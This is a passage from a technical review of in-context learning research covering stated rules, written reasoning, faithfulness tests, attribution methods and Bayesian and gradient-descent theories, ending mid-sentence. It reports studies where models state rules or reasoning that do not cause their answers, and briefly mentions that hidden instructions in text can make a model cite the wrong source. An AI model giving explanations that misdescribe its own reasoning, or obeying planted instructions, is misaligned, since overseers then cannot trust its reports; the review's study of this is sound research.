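About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a stated rule that was wrong or relied on an accidental pattern, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed taking the least frequent values, sorting them by number and returning the second smallest. This rule fitted the demonstrations and gave the right answer. People saw colours instead of numbers, so they had less opportunity to find such a pattern. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might also use such shortcuts if they saw the numbers.

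*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, on text adventures. In one, the weapon that defeats a guardian depends on the guardian's class and role, and the demonstrations are accounts of earlier adventures. Across models and tasks, the score for stating the rule correlated at 0.54 with efficient success. For people the correlation was 0.85, but only seven took part. Some models, most noticeably Gemini, did fairly well despite rule scores near zero.

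Further tests on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B gave evidence of both rule-following and copying. In several tasks, success rose until the demonstrations contained enough information to determine the rule, then levelled off, as expected if the models were inferring the rule. In another task, success peaked earlier and followed the odds of guessing correctly from the items already shown, which suggests copying.

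A model might also state the wrong rule because several rules fit the demonstrations. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, ruled this out by using 100 or 200 demonstrations that only one rule in the permitted class could explain, such as "the second attribute is low and the fifth is medium or high". Four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters often predicted well but rarely recovered the whole rule. Their stated rules included irrelevant attributes and allowed too many levels. Hints about the relevant attributes and their levels helped greatly, but one unnecessary level in the hint could undo much of the gain.

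Training on both tasks taught one of these models to state rules much better without hurting its predictions. But the training rewarded correct rules and correct predictions separately, and did not require the model to use its stated rules to make predictions. A model trained this way may therefore state better rules without describing any more accurately how it makes predictions.

*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that models that state more accurate rules also answer more accurately. This compares different models, though, and a stronger model could be better at both for unrelated reasons. In *MatheMagic* (2025), which tests arithmetic under altered rules, GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4% when told the rule and 47.3% when given 512 examples instead. GPT-5 scored 83.7% with the rule and 87.7% with the examples, so it did not need to be told the rule.

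### Does written reasoning help?

Most models on *MIR-Bench* did better without written reasoning. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect across 16 models and nine datasets, with direct answers scoring 5.1 percentage points higher on average.

First they had models write irrelevant text before answering, either Shakespeare's sonnets or a countdown. Accuracy generally fell as this text got longer, so the distance between the demonstrations and the answer explains some of the loss. When they moved the model's written reasoning in front of the demonstrations, accuracy improved substantially but remained below that of direct answers. On two datasets, irrelevant text lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did. The content of the reasoning must therefore also contribute to the loss.

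On MiniSCAN, the models both inferred the right pattern and correctly applied the true one in only 5.32% of cases, yet they answered 16.65% correctly with written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the process behind direct answers also operates during written reasoning and often produces the correct answer when the written rule is wrong.

Longer reasoning didn't clearly solve this in early 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 26.8% on three of the datasets, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 26.5% by answering directly, with less than a tenth as many tokens. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gave models transcripts of games with invented rules and asked them to state the rules. On one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while reasoning models scored below 25%. GPT-4o also judged whether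 the stated rules were correct, and it may have favoured its own way of describing them.

Jin and colleagues model reasoning as a series of corrections to a belief. If $e_k$ is the error after step $k$, then

$$e_k = (1-\gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma_k\varepsilon_k.$$

Here $\alpha_k$ measures how well the model chose its next sub-question, $\varepsilon_k$ is the random error in answering it, and $\gamma_k$ is how far the model moves its belief in response. A misleading sub-question has a negative $\alpha_k$ and increases the error. They conclude that reasoning beyond a certain best length does harm.

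The equation needs a further assumption to give that result. Suppose $\gamma$ is constant and every step draws $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ independently from the same distributions, with $\varepsilon$ averaging zero. The expected squared error $E_k$ then follows

$$E_k = q\,E_{k-1} + c, \qquad q=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\gamma\alpha)^2\big], \quad c=\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon\|^2.$$

This sequence only falls or only rises. For reasoning to help at first and hurt later, the later steps must differ from the earlier ones, for example because the model drifts away from the question. The equation doesn't explain why they would differ.

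More recent results show a greater benefit from reasoning. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested 12 models on a version of a classic psychology task in which the solver proposes examples and learns whether they fit a hidden rule. Reasoning models generally did better, and the most successful models tried to refute their own hypotheses. DeepSeek's scores on ARC also rose with reasoning effort. Writing probably helps most when a model uses it to test candidate rules.

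### Whether the stated rule causes the answer

The agreement that Beger and colleagues found between rules and grids doesn't show that the rules produced the grids. *RFEval* (2026) treats consistency and causal influence as separate requirements for faithful reasoning. To test for causal influence, a researcher changes the stated reasoning and checks whether the answer changes.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on tasks in which an intermediate text fully determines the answer. In one task, a model marks the items on a grading checklist and then gives the total score. The researchers edited the intermediate text and asked for a new answer. On a fact-checking task, the original answer followed from the model's own intermediate text in about 72% of cases, but in only 49% of cases did the original answer follow from the original text and the new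 answer from the edited text. On a code-tracing task, the figures for the largest Qwen3 model were 74% and 16%.

The original code and its input were still in the prompt, so a model could ignore the edited trace and work out the answer again. Doing so shows that the trace alone doesn't determine the answer. But it can be a sensible response to a corrupted step, and it doesn't prove that the model had ignored its own trace before the edit. With a few-shot prompt, a model can likewise state a rule, ignore it, and work out the answer from the demonstrations, which are still there.

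None of these tasks involved inducing a rule, and Somov and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) changed internal activations instead of the text, in small Qwen3 models that looked up facts in several steps. About three quarters of the stated steps influenced the answer in the expected way. Tests that edited the text gave a higher proportion in every condition, perhaps because the model can respond to the edit itself.

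The corresponding experiment for rule induction would change "smallest number" to "number in the middle position" partway through a model's reasoning and test which rule its answers follow. The demonstrations should stay in the prompt, and the queries should be ones for which the two rules give different answers. Asking a model which demonstration mattered also relies on the model's own account, so it needs a similar check. Tools that turn activations into text need one too.

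### A useful rule that doesn't describe the computation

A correct rule is useful even if the model didn't use it to produce its answers. Someone who wants to transform a thousand lists can read the rule, test it on known cases and run it as a program. Qiu and colleagues found that running rules as programs generally lost less accuracy than answering directly when the test lists were longer than those in the demonstrations. A written rule can also reveal an accidental pattern, such as sorting colours by their numbers, that wouldn't be visible in a correct grid.

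Requiring the model to state its rule has practical limits. On small ARC-like grids, GPT-4 answered 33% of queries correctly when it responded directly, but running its best written rules gave only 19%, so the requirement would have lost many correct answers.

The stated rule doesn't explain the model's direct answers. In the invented example, "return the number in the middle position" may be what the user wanted, but it predicts none of the model's three answers correctly. If a program runs the rule, the rule does cause the output, and anyone can follow that step. But this still doesn't explain how the model got from the demonstrations to the rule, which is the inductive part of the task.

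## Attributing the answer to particular demonstrations

Input attribution scores each part of a prompt by how much it contributed to the model's output. Researchers usually compute the score by changing part of the prompt and measuring how the probability of the answer changes, so the score doesn't depend on the model's own account of its reasoning. They developed these methods to explain single predictions, for example by showing that the word *excellent* led a classifier to call a film review positive. In a few-shot prompt, the demonstrations also convey what the task is. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes crediting particular demonstrations as a new class of problem with no obvious counterpart among the methods it covers.

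Ordinary prompts are a poor test of attribution methods because nobody knows which demonstration the model relied on. Several may have been equally useful, or none may have mattered if the model already knew the task. Ye and colleagues, whose third-letter puzzles appeared in the first section, built prompts in which one demonstration determines which rule is correct. In another of their tasks, *aa*→*aaaa* and *hh*→*hhhh* fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters", but *ttt*→*ttttt* fits only "add two letters". The correct answer for the query *i* is therefore *iii*, not *ii*. If a model answers *iii* because of *ttt*→*ttttt*, a good attribution method should give that demonstration a high score.

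### Four ways to compute a score

Let $q(y \mid X)$ be the probability of the answer $y$ after the prompt $X$, which the model receives as a sequence of token vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Input erasure hides part $i$ of the prompt and measures the loss:

$$S_{\text{IE}}(i) = q(y \mid X) - q(y \mid X_{\neg i}).$$

Ye and colleagues hid one demonstration at a time by blocking attention to it in every layer, so that the other tokens kept their positions.

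The other three methods use the gradient $g_i = \nabla_{x_i}\, q(y \mid X)$, which measures how strongly the probability responds to tiny changes in each number of a token's vector:

$$S_{\text{GN}}(i) = \lVert g_i \rVert_1, \qquad S_{\text{I×G}}(i) = g_i \cdot x_i,$$

$$S_{\text{IG}}(i) = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i}\, q\big(y \mid X' + \alpha (X - X')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

Gradient norm (GN) sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Input×gradient (I×G) takes the dot product of the gradient and the token's vector, so positive and negative terms can cancel. For a gradient $g=(1,-3)$ and token vector $x=(3,1)$, the gradient norm is 4 and input×gradient is 0. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline prompt $X'$, here all zeros, to the real prompt. All three methods score a demonstration by summing its tokens' scores.

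A contrastive version asks why the model gave $y$ instead of a particular alternative, the foil $y_f$. In these tasks, the foil is the answer under the rejected rule:

$$S^*_{\text{IE}}(i) = S_{\text{IE}}(i; y) - S_{\text{IE}}(i; y_f), \qquad g^*_i = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y \mid X) - q(y_f \mid X)\big).$$

The contrastive forms of gradient norm and input×gradient replace $g_i$ with $g^*_i$. Ye and colleagues used contrastive versions of every method except integrated gradients.

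The following probabilities are invented to show the calculation for erasure. They treat *iii* and *ii* as single vocabulary items.

| Hidden demonstration | $q(\textit{iii})$ | $q(\textit{ii})$ | Erasure score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.06 | | |
| *aa*→*aaaa* | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| *hh*→*hhhh* | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| *ttt*→*ttttt* | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.09 |

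For the last row, the plain score is $0.90-0.35=0.55$, and the contrastive score is $0.55-(0.06-0.60)=1.09$. The contrastive scores are about twice the plain ones because the two answers share nearly all the probability, so one gains what the other loses. The contrast then doesn't change the ranking, which may be why Ye and colleagues found very similar patterns with and without it.

The two ambiguous demonstrations score close to zero, although the model needs one of them to compare with *ttt*→*ttttt*. Either can replace the other, so hiding only one has little effect. Erasure measures whether the model can do without a demonstration, which isn't quite the same as whether the model used it. If the prompt contained two decisive demonstrations, both might score near zero.

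### How often the methods found the decisive demonstration

Ye and colleagues tested two Llama-2 models, three Gemma-2 models and Mistral-7B, which range from 2 to 27 billion parameters. They wrote 360 questions for each of six tasks and used prompts with 10, 50 or 100 demonstrations. They never put the decisive demonstration first, because the second demonstration would then be the informative one for a model that processes the prompt in order.

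They counted how often the decisive demonstration got the highest score and how often it was among the top two. They used the second measure because the model also needs an ambiguous demonstration for comparison. With 10 demonstrations, random choice would succeed 10% of the time on the first measure and 20% on the second.

The sixth task was associative recall, in which the model only has to look up the value that the prompt pairs with a given key. The other five each offer two rules. For Gemma-2-2B, erasure gave these results:

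| Choice between two rules | Decisive demonstration scored highest | Among the top two |
|---|---|---|
| Letter in a fixed position, or odd one out | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| Add letters, or multiply them | 92.2% | 93.1% |
| Label depends on the verb, or on the object | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| Label depends on the verb's form, or on the first word | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Label depends on an adjective, or on title case | 51.1% | 59.0% |

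Erasure generally did best of the methods, as expected, since the model shouldn't be able to do without the decisive demonstration. But on four of these tasks, erasure missed that demonstration almost half the time.

Ye and colleagues attribute the misses to the model's preference for certain rules. When they left out the decisive demonstration, Gemma-2-2B strongly favored one of the two rules. In the letter task it almost always gave the letter in the fixed position, so it was right 98% of the time when that was the correct rule and 0.5% of the time when it wasn't. It was just as one-sided on the verb-or-object and verb-form tasks. If the model would have chosen the correct rule anyway, hiding the decisive demonstration changes little, so that demonstration gets a low score. Each rule was correct in half the questions, so a success rate near 50% is about what this explanation predicts.

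It works less well for the other two tasks. The model's preference was similar in both, 65.5% for multiplying letters and 68.5% for the adjective rule, but erasure succeeded 92% of the time on one and 51% on the other, so something besides the preferred rule must matter there.

Among the gradient methods, gradient norm tended to do best, and integrated gradients did worst on all six tasks. Ye and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients suits single words better than prompts. The path from zero to the vector for *excellent* may pass through something like "okay" and "good", but a whole prompt scaled to half strength may no longer represent the same task. Replacing the zero baseline with padding tokens made the results worse in Gemma-2-2B. No method worked reliably on the three tasks with true-or-false labels.

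Gradient norm's token scores are never negative, so a longer demonstration can get a higher total just by having more tokens. This is a concern in the task with added letters, where the decisive demonstration must differ in length from the ambiguous ones.

### Attention, similarity and the model's own choice

Simple baselines did worse overall. Adding up the attention paid to each demonstration rarely identified the right one. Choosing the demonstration spelled most like the query and its answer was a fairly strong baseline, but gradient norm often beat it.

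As another baseline, Ye and colleagues numbered the demonstrations, gave the model the correct answer to the query, and asked it to select the single most helpful demonstration. This worked well for associative recall in the larger models but usually poorly elsewhere. Like a stated rule, a correct choice may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In associative recall, the model can choose correctly just by finding the demonstration with the same key as the query.

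Gradient methods tended to do worse in larger models, while the models' own choices improved. With more demonstrations, the models' own choices became less accurate on every task in all four models for which the paper reports the trend. Gradient norm's accuracy tended to rise with more demonstrations in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and task, even though a random choice among 100 demonstrations is right only 1% of the time. These trends come from three prompt lengths and models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's largest systems.

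An attribution method that is robust to many short demonstrations may not be robust on long documents. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces answers back to passages in long contexts, reports that summed gradient norms were noisy and performed poorly. It also found that asking a model to cite its sources was often unreliable, and that instructions hidden in the text could make the model cite the wrong passage.

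Attribution is harder still when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that noise in gradient scores can accumulate over the many steps of generating a text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats both the prompt and the model's intermediate thoughts as possible sources of the answer. If a model has written "the rule adds two letters" before answering, that sentence could be the main source of *iii*. A researcher would then have to attribute the sentence to the demonstrations.

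### The effect of training on the tasks

The main results come from fine-tuned models. Ye and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each task so that it would reliably use the decisive demonstration. The training and test prompts used different tokens. The one exception was Gemma-2-27B on associative recall, which it already did well enough without training. After training, accuracy on few-shot prompts was mostly above 97%. Without demonstrations, the models did no better than chance, so training hadn't taught them to answer without using the demonstrations.

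The extra training may still have made the task less inductive. A model that has practised both "add" and "multiply" needs the demonstrations mainly to choose between two familiar rules and to find the number of letters to add. This is closer to recognising a task than to learning a new one. Without the extra training, the original models showed similar patterns across tasks and methods, but attribution was rather inaccurate on the tasks based on linguistic patterns.

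An earlier Japanese paper by the same four researchers, *文脈内学習における文脈内事例の寄与度推定* (葉, 栗林 and colleagues, 2024), got quite different results. It used three demonstrations and two Llama 2 models, and reported no fine-tuning. Plain gradient norm found the decisive demonstration more than 80% of the time, while erasure and the other four methods stayed near the chance rate of 33%. Even so, removing the decisive demonstration from the prompt lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.2% to 47.2%, while removing an ambiguous one lowered it only to 65.4%.

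Erasure may have failed there because the researchers replaced one token's vector at a time with zeros and added up the effects, whereas the later study hid the whole demonstration. The studies also differed in fine-tuning and the number of demonstrations, so the cause is uncertain.

The Japanese paper also measured effects on logits instead of probabilities. Logits don't have to add up to one, so contrasting two answers can change the ranking of the demonstrations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, contrastive gradient norm scored the first demonstration highest in every case. It identified the decisive demonstration about a third of the time only because that demonstration came first that often.

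### Replacing a demonstration instead of hiding it

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, measured the influence of a demonstration by making it follow a different rule. In one of their two tasks, the model has to work out which arithmetic operation the demonstrations use, and every demonstration supports the right operation equally well. Changing a single demonstration lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across four small models and both tasks, and by as much as 58 points. The drop depended on the position of the changed demonstration and persisted even when there were seven correct ones.

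When the change turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer usually followed the new rule, as it did in 81% of such cases for Qwen3-4B on the arithmetic task. Erasing a demonstration could easily fail to reveal this influence, because the remaining demonstrations would still support the right operation. Hiding a demonstration can therefore have little effect even when changing it has a large one, and neither result alone measures its "true" contribution.

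### Where the information enters and where the model reads it

Bakalova and colleagues found that ambiguous demonstrations can contribute to an answer indirectly. Gemma-2 2B had to turn verbs from the present into the past tense, and in the ambiguous demonstrations the two forms were identical, as in *cut*→*cut*, which also fits copying. With seven of ten demonstrations ambiguous, the model still got 95% right. Replacing the information that the final position received from the ambiguous demonstrations had little effect, so the task information at that position came mainly from the unambiguous ones. But the ambiguous demonstrations had changed how the model represented the unambiguous ones, in a way that helped it override copying. An attribution score for the final step would not include that earlier contribution. Wang and colleagues also found attention heads that shift towards unambiguous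 demonstrations.

A similar gap appears between the labels and inputs within each demonstration. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, gave three models pairs of classification prompts that differed only in which label stood for which class. They then replaced attention's contributions from chosen positions in one prompt with those from the other. Replacing the contributions from the labels reproduced 91% to 99% of the effect that changing the mapping had on the answer's score, while replacing those from the inputs reproduced 2% to 11%.

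The inputs were still essential. When Chen and colleagues kept the same inputs and labels but broke up their pairing, the share of answers that followed the mapping fell, in one model from 84.8% to 54.3% on sentiment classification. The model must have combined information from the inputs and labels in earlier layers and stored the result at the labels. Attributing the answer to the labels therefore identifies where the last step gets its information, but not where that information came from.

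Even a method that always picked *ttt*→*ttttt* as the decisive demonstration would leave most of the computation unknown. One model might extract "the output is two letters longer" from that demonstration. Another might use it only to reject doubling, and get the number two from *aa*→*aaaa*. Both could answer *iii* with the demonstration and *ii* without it, so they could have identical erasure scores. The scores also don't show how either model gets from *i* to *iii*. To find out, a researcher has to examine what that demonstration adds to the residual stream and what later components do with it.

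## Mathematical theories and small models trained for the purpose

Theorists write down a procedure that would get the right answer from the demonstrations, then ask whether a language model carries it out, whereas attribution starts from a model's answer and works back to the prompt. The two main candidates are Bayesian inference and gradient descent. In the Bayesian account, the model weighs rules it already knows by how well they fit the demonstrations. In the gradient-descent account, the model fits a small function to the demonstrations during its forward pass, much as training fits a network's weights to data.

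### Weighing two rules

Suppose a model has learned only two rules, "double" and "add 2", and starts with a probability of 0.7 for "double" and 0.3 for "add 2" because pretraining made doubling more familiar. To account for mistakes in the prompt, suppose it also assigns each demonstration a probability of 0.95 of fitting the true rule and 0.05 of breaking it. Bayes' rule multiplies each rule's starting probability, called a prior, by the probability of every demonstration under that rule, then rescales the results to add up to one.

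| | "Double" | "Add 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| After 2→4 | 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 | 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 |
| After 3→5 | 0.665 × 0.05 = 0.033 | 0.285 × 0.95 = 0.271 |
| Rescaled (posterior) | 0.109 | 0.891 |

The ambiguous demonstration 2→4 leaves the ratio between the rules at 7 to 3. The demonstration 3→5 then multiplies the odds of "add 2" by 19. For the query 4, the answer 6 has a probability of about 0.85 and the answer 8 about 0.10, with the rest going to errors.

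In logarithms, the multiplications become a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{add 2})}{P(\text{double})} = \log\frac{0.3}{0.7} + (n_{\text{add}} - n_{\text{double}})\,\log\frac{0.95}{0.05},$$

where $n_{\text{add}}$ and $n_{\text{double}}$ count the demonstrations that fit only one of the rules. This has the same form as the sum $S$ that reconciled the results on random and flipped labels. The habit $b$ becomes the logarithm of the prior odds, and the weight $w$ depends on how reliable the model takes demonstrations to be. A habit worth 15 demonstrations would then need prior odds of $19^{15}$ to one at an error rate of 5%, which is absurd, but only about 440 to one at an error rate of 40%. A Bayesian reading of those experiments therefore needs a model that treats demonstrations as quite unreliable.

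### Where the prior comes from

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that ordinary next-token training could produce this kind of inference as a by-product. A short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts such a text better if it has worked out what kind of text it is. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the same inference leads to "Polish". Xie and colleagues call whatever the model infers about the text a concept, and write the prediction as an average over concepts:

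$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

The difficulty is that few-shot prompts don't look like pretraining text, since no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each such jump is misleading evidence about the concept. In the theory, every document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each one, and the concept sets the probabilities of the moves. Let $\theta^*$ be the concept behind the prompt and $\theta$ a rival. The model can tell them apart if

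$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

The left side sums the average evidence for $\theta^*$ over $\theta$ from each of a demonstration's $k$ tokens. The right side bounds the error from the unnatural jumps. If the inequality holds for every rival, each additional demonstration shrinks the rivals' weight by a roughly constant factor, and with enough demonstrations the predictions become as accurate as possible. The proof assumes the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly and that $\theta^*$ is one of the concepts in that text.

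Under this theory, the inputs are evidence about the concept regardless of which outputs they are paired with. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that unrelated inputs often did more harm than random labels.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts and trained small networks on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. When the training text came from a single concept, accuracy didn't rise with more demonstrations. Learning from the prompt also failed when the text contained every possible transition between tokens but was not generated from concepts.

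In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training. In this form, then, the theory explains how a model recognises a task but not how it could learn a new one. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might recombine familiar parts, as the Stanford AI Lab's blog post also proposed, but they didn't test this.

The theory doesn't specify a mechanism either. LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention, did better than transformers on the same data. In one setting they reached 95.8%, against 84.7% for the largest transformer, which had four times as many parameters. Both kinds of network may be approximating the same posterior with different computations.

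### One gradient step written as attention

The gradient-descent account does propose a mechanism, at least for a simple family of rules. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, $y = w \cdot x$, and the model has to find the weights $w$ from $N$ demonstrations. The squared error of a guess $w$ is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

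The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, so gradient descent moves $w$ the opposite way, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ sets. Starting from $w=0$, the first step gives

$$w_1 = 0 - \eta\,\nabla L(0) = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,x_i,$$

and the prediction for a query $x_q$ is

$$\hat y = w_1\cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

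A linear attention head, which has no softmax, outputs the sum of the value vectors, each weighted by the dot product of its key and the query. If the query is $x_q$, the keys are the inputs $x_i$ and the values are $\frac{\eta}{N}y_i$, the head outputs exactly $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top x_q$.

Take the rule $y=2x$ with the demonstrations 1→2 and 2→4, the query 3 and $\eta=0.4$. The prediction is

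$$\frac{0.4}{2}\,\big(2\cdot(1\cdot 3) + 4\cdot(2\cdot 3)\big) = 0.2\,(6+24) = 6,$$

which is correct. The learning rate suits these inputs exactly, however. With the demonstrations 1→2 and 3→6 instead, the same step gives 12. A smaller rate is safer but needs more steps. With the original pair and $\eta=0.1$, the prediction is 1.5 after one step and 5.66 after ten. In a transformer, each further step could take place in a further layer.

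The formula can be computed in two orders that give the same result. One is to add up $y_i x_i$ first, which produces a rule, $w_1$, and then apply that rule to the query. The other, which the attention head uses, is to multiply each $x_i$ by $x_q$ first and then add up the demonstrations' outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches the query. For this family of tasks, inferring a rule and predicting from similar demonstrations therefore differ only in the order of multiplication.

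Gradient descent also needs the right family of functions, which pretraining has to supply, as in the Bayesian account. For the demonstrations 2→4 and 3→5, the best weight without a constant term is 23/13, which gives about 7.1 for the query 4, while "add 2" gives 6 and "double" gives 8.

### Transformers trained on regression

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave this construction and then tested whether training produces it. They trained a single layer of linear attention on a stream of regression problems, each with new random weights, ten demonstrations and inputs of ten numbers. The trained layer's predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step with a well-chosen learning rate, even for inputs on a different scale from those in training. Mixing the trained weights with the constructed ones left the error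 unchanged. *One Step of Gradient Descent Is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) also concerns a single layer of linear self-attention.

Two other projects from 2022 used more ordinary transformers. Garg and colleagues, in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained them on linear functions and found that they could match standard methods such as least squares, which solves for the best weights directly. Akyürek and colleagues, in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, constructed one step of gradient descent from several layers, including MLPs, and showed that trained transformers perform as well as gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues object that equal performance doesn't show that training produces the constructed weights. They compared weights directly, which is better evidence, but in a much simpler network.

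Even among these small models, the algorithm isn't settled. Akyürek and colleagues found that only smaller models behaved like gradient descent, while larger ones behaved like least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues found that deeper models improve on plain gradient descent by also transforming the inputs between steps. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) describes a related result by Ahn and colleagues, in which the best single layer first multiplies the gradient by a matrix that reflects the statistics of the training tasks. There is strong evidence that small transformers can learn to do something close to gradient descent on regression, but these models were trained only on regression.

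### Testing pretrained models for Bayesian consistency

If a model's predictions come from a posterior over rules, data that the model makes up can't change those predictions on average. Suppose someone has seen two heads and one tail from a coin and began by treating every possible bias as equally likely. The probability of heads on the next toss is 3/5. An imagined head would raise it to 4/6, and an imagined tail would lower it to 3/6. The average is

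$$\tfrac35\cdot\tfrac46 + \tfrac25\cdot\tfrac36 = \tfrac35,$$

the same as before. This is the martingale property.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this question on models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 and GPT-4. They showed a model 50 coin flips and let it continue the sequence many times. When the continuations were 25 flips long, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they were 100 flips long, the models failed more often. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even with fairly short continuations. In another test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than it should with more data.

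Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. The failures on short continuations are stronger evidence for this than those on long ones, which are weak evidence, as they recognise. A model that has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step will go wrong at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones.

Later work softened this conclusion slightly. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one text. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. But a model that reads its own earlier answers may settle simply by reproducing their frequencies, and Kim and colleagues suggest a feedback loop of this sort. Stable averages are also necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. The test included no demonstrations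 of a task, so it provides little evidence about how a model infers a rule.

For few-shot prompts, the order effects described earlier are more direct evidence, since the order of the examples doesn't affect a posterior. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) acknowledges that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, and proposes measuring how far a model's predictions differ from a Bayesian reference. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models are more consistent with the theorem.

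Many models are probably approximately Bayesian, but that description rules out very little. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti implies that any predictor that ignores order, for sequences of every length, is Bayesian with some prior. A model could therefore pass all of these tests with any of an enormous range of priors, and the tests wouldn't show which rules it considers or where it represents them.

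Written reasoning changes the results here too. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models for probabilities after each new piece of evidence, in games of Twenty Questions and in invented worlds where the task is to classify a protein. Models generally violated Bayes' rule without reasoning, but could calculate exact posteriors when they reasoned. With code, they came close even where no exact formula exists. A model that can do Bayesian calculations when asked doesn't necessarily use them to answer a few-shot prompt.

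### Testing pretrained models for gradient descent

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some set of transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on the demonstrations from the claim that the weights of real language models do so. The regression experiments support only the first claim, because their models were trained solely on sequences of input-output pairs from the same family of tasks used to test them, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text.

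One of their weaker arguments against the second claim is that the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at the size of LLaMA 7B, while the real ones are far less sparse. Dense weights don't rule out the construction, because von Oswald and colleagues require only that certain products of matrices match it, and a sparse matrix can become dense when written in different coordinates.

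The effect of demonstration order is a stronger argument against equating few-shot learning with gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the demonstrations, so it gives the same result in any order. Variants that process demonstrations one at a time do depend on order, but when Shen and colleagues measured the effect on a news-classification task, LLaMA 7B's few-shot predictions varied considerably more than those variants' predictions did.

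They also fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the same one to eight demonstrations used in the few-shot prompts, and compared the ten most likely next tokens under each method. These tokens overlapped less between the two methods than between two few-shot prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. With eight demonstrations, fine-tuning reached only 42% accuracy on the news task and 49% on film reviews. It needed 512 demonstrations to reach 69% and 75%, roughly the accuracy of prompting with a few demonstrations.

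This makes it unlikely that a few-shot prompt has the same effect as ordinary fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence against a small gradient-descent procedure somewhere inside the model. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model or one value matrix, and they concede that they couldn't search every part of the network for a hidden sub-model. Poor agreement on likely tokens also doesn't prove that the underlying algorithm differs, because two fine-tuned versions of the model with different learning rates and training lengths tended to agree poorly with each other too. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

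### Implicit weight updates

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived a connection between prompts and weights that holds exactly, in ordinary transformers with softmax. Let $A(C,x)$ be the output of an attention layer at the query when the context $C$, here the demonstrations, is present, and $A(x)$ its output when the context is absent. The MLP that follows begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix $W$. Leaving out the connections that skip a layer, define

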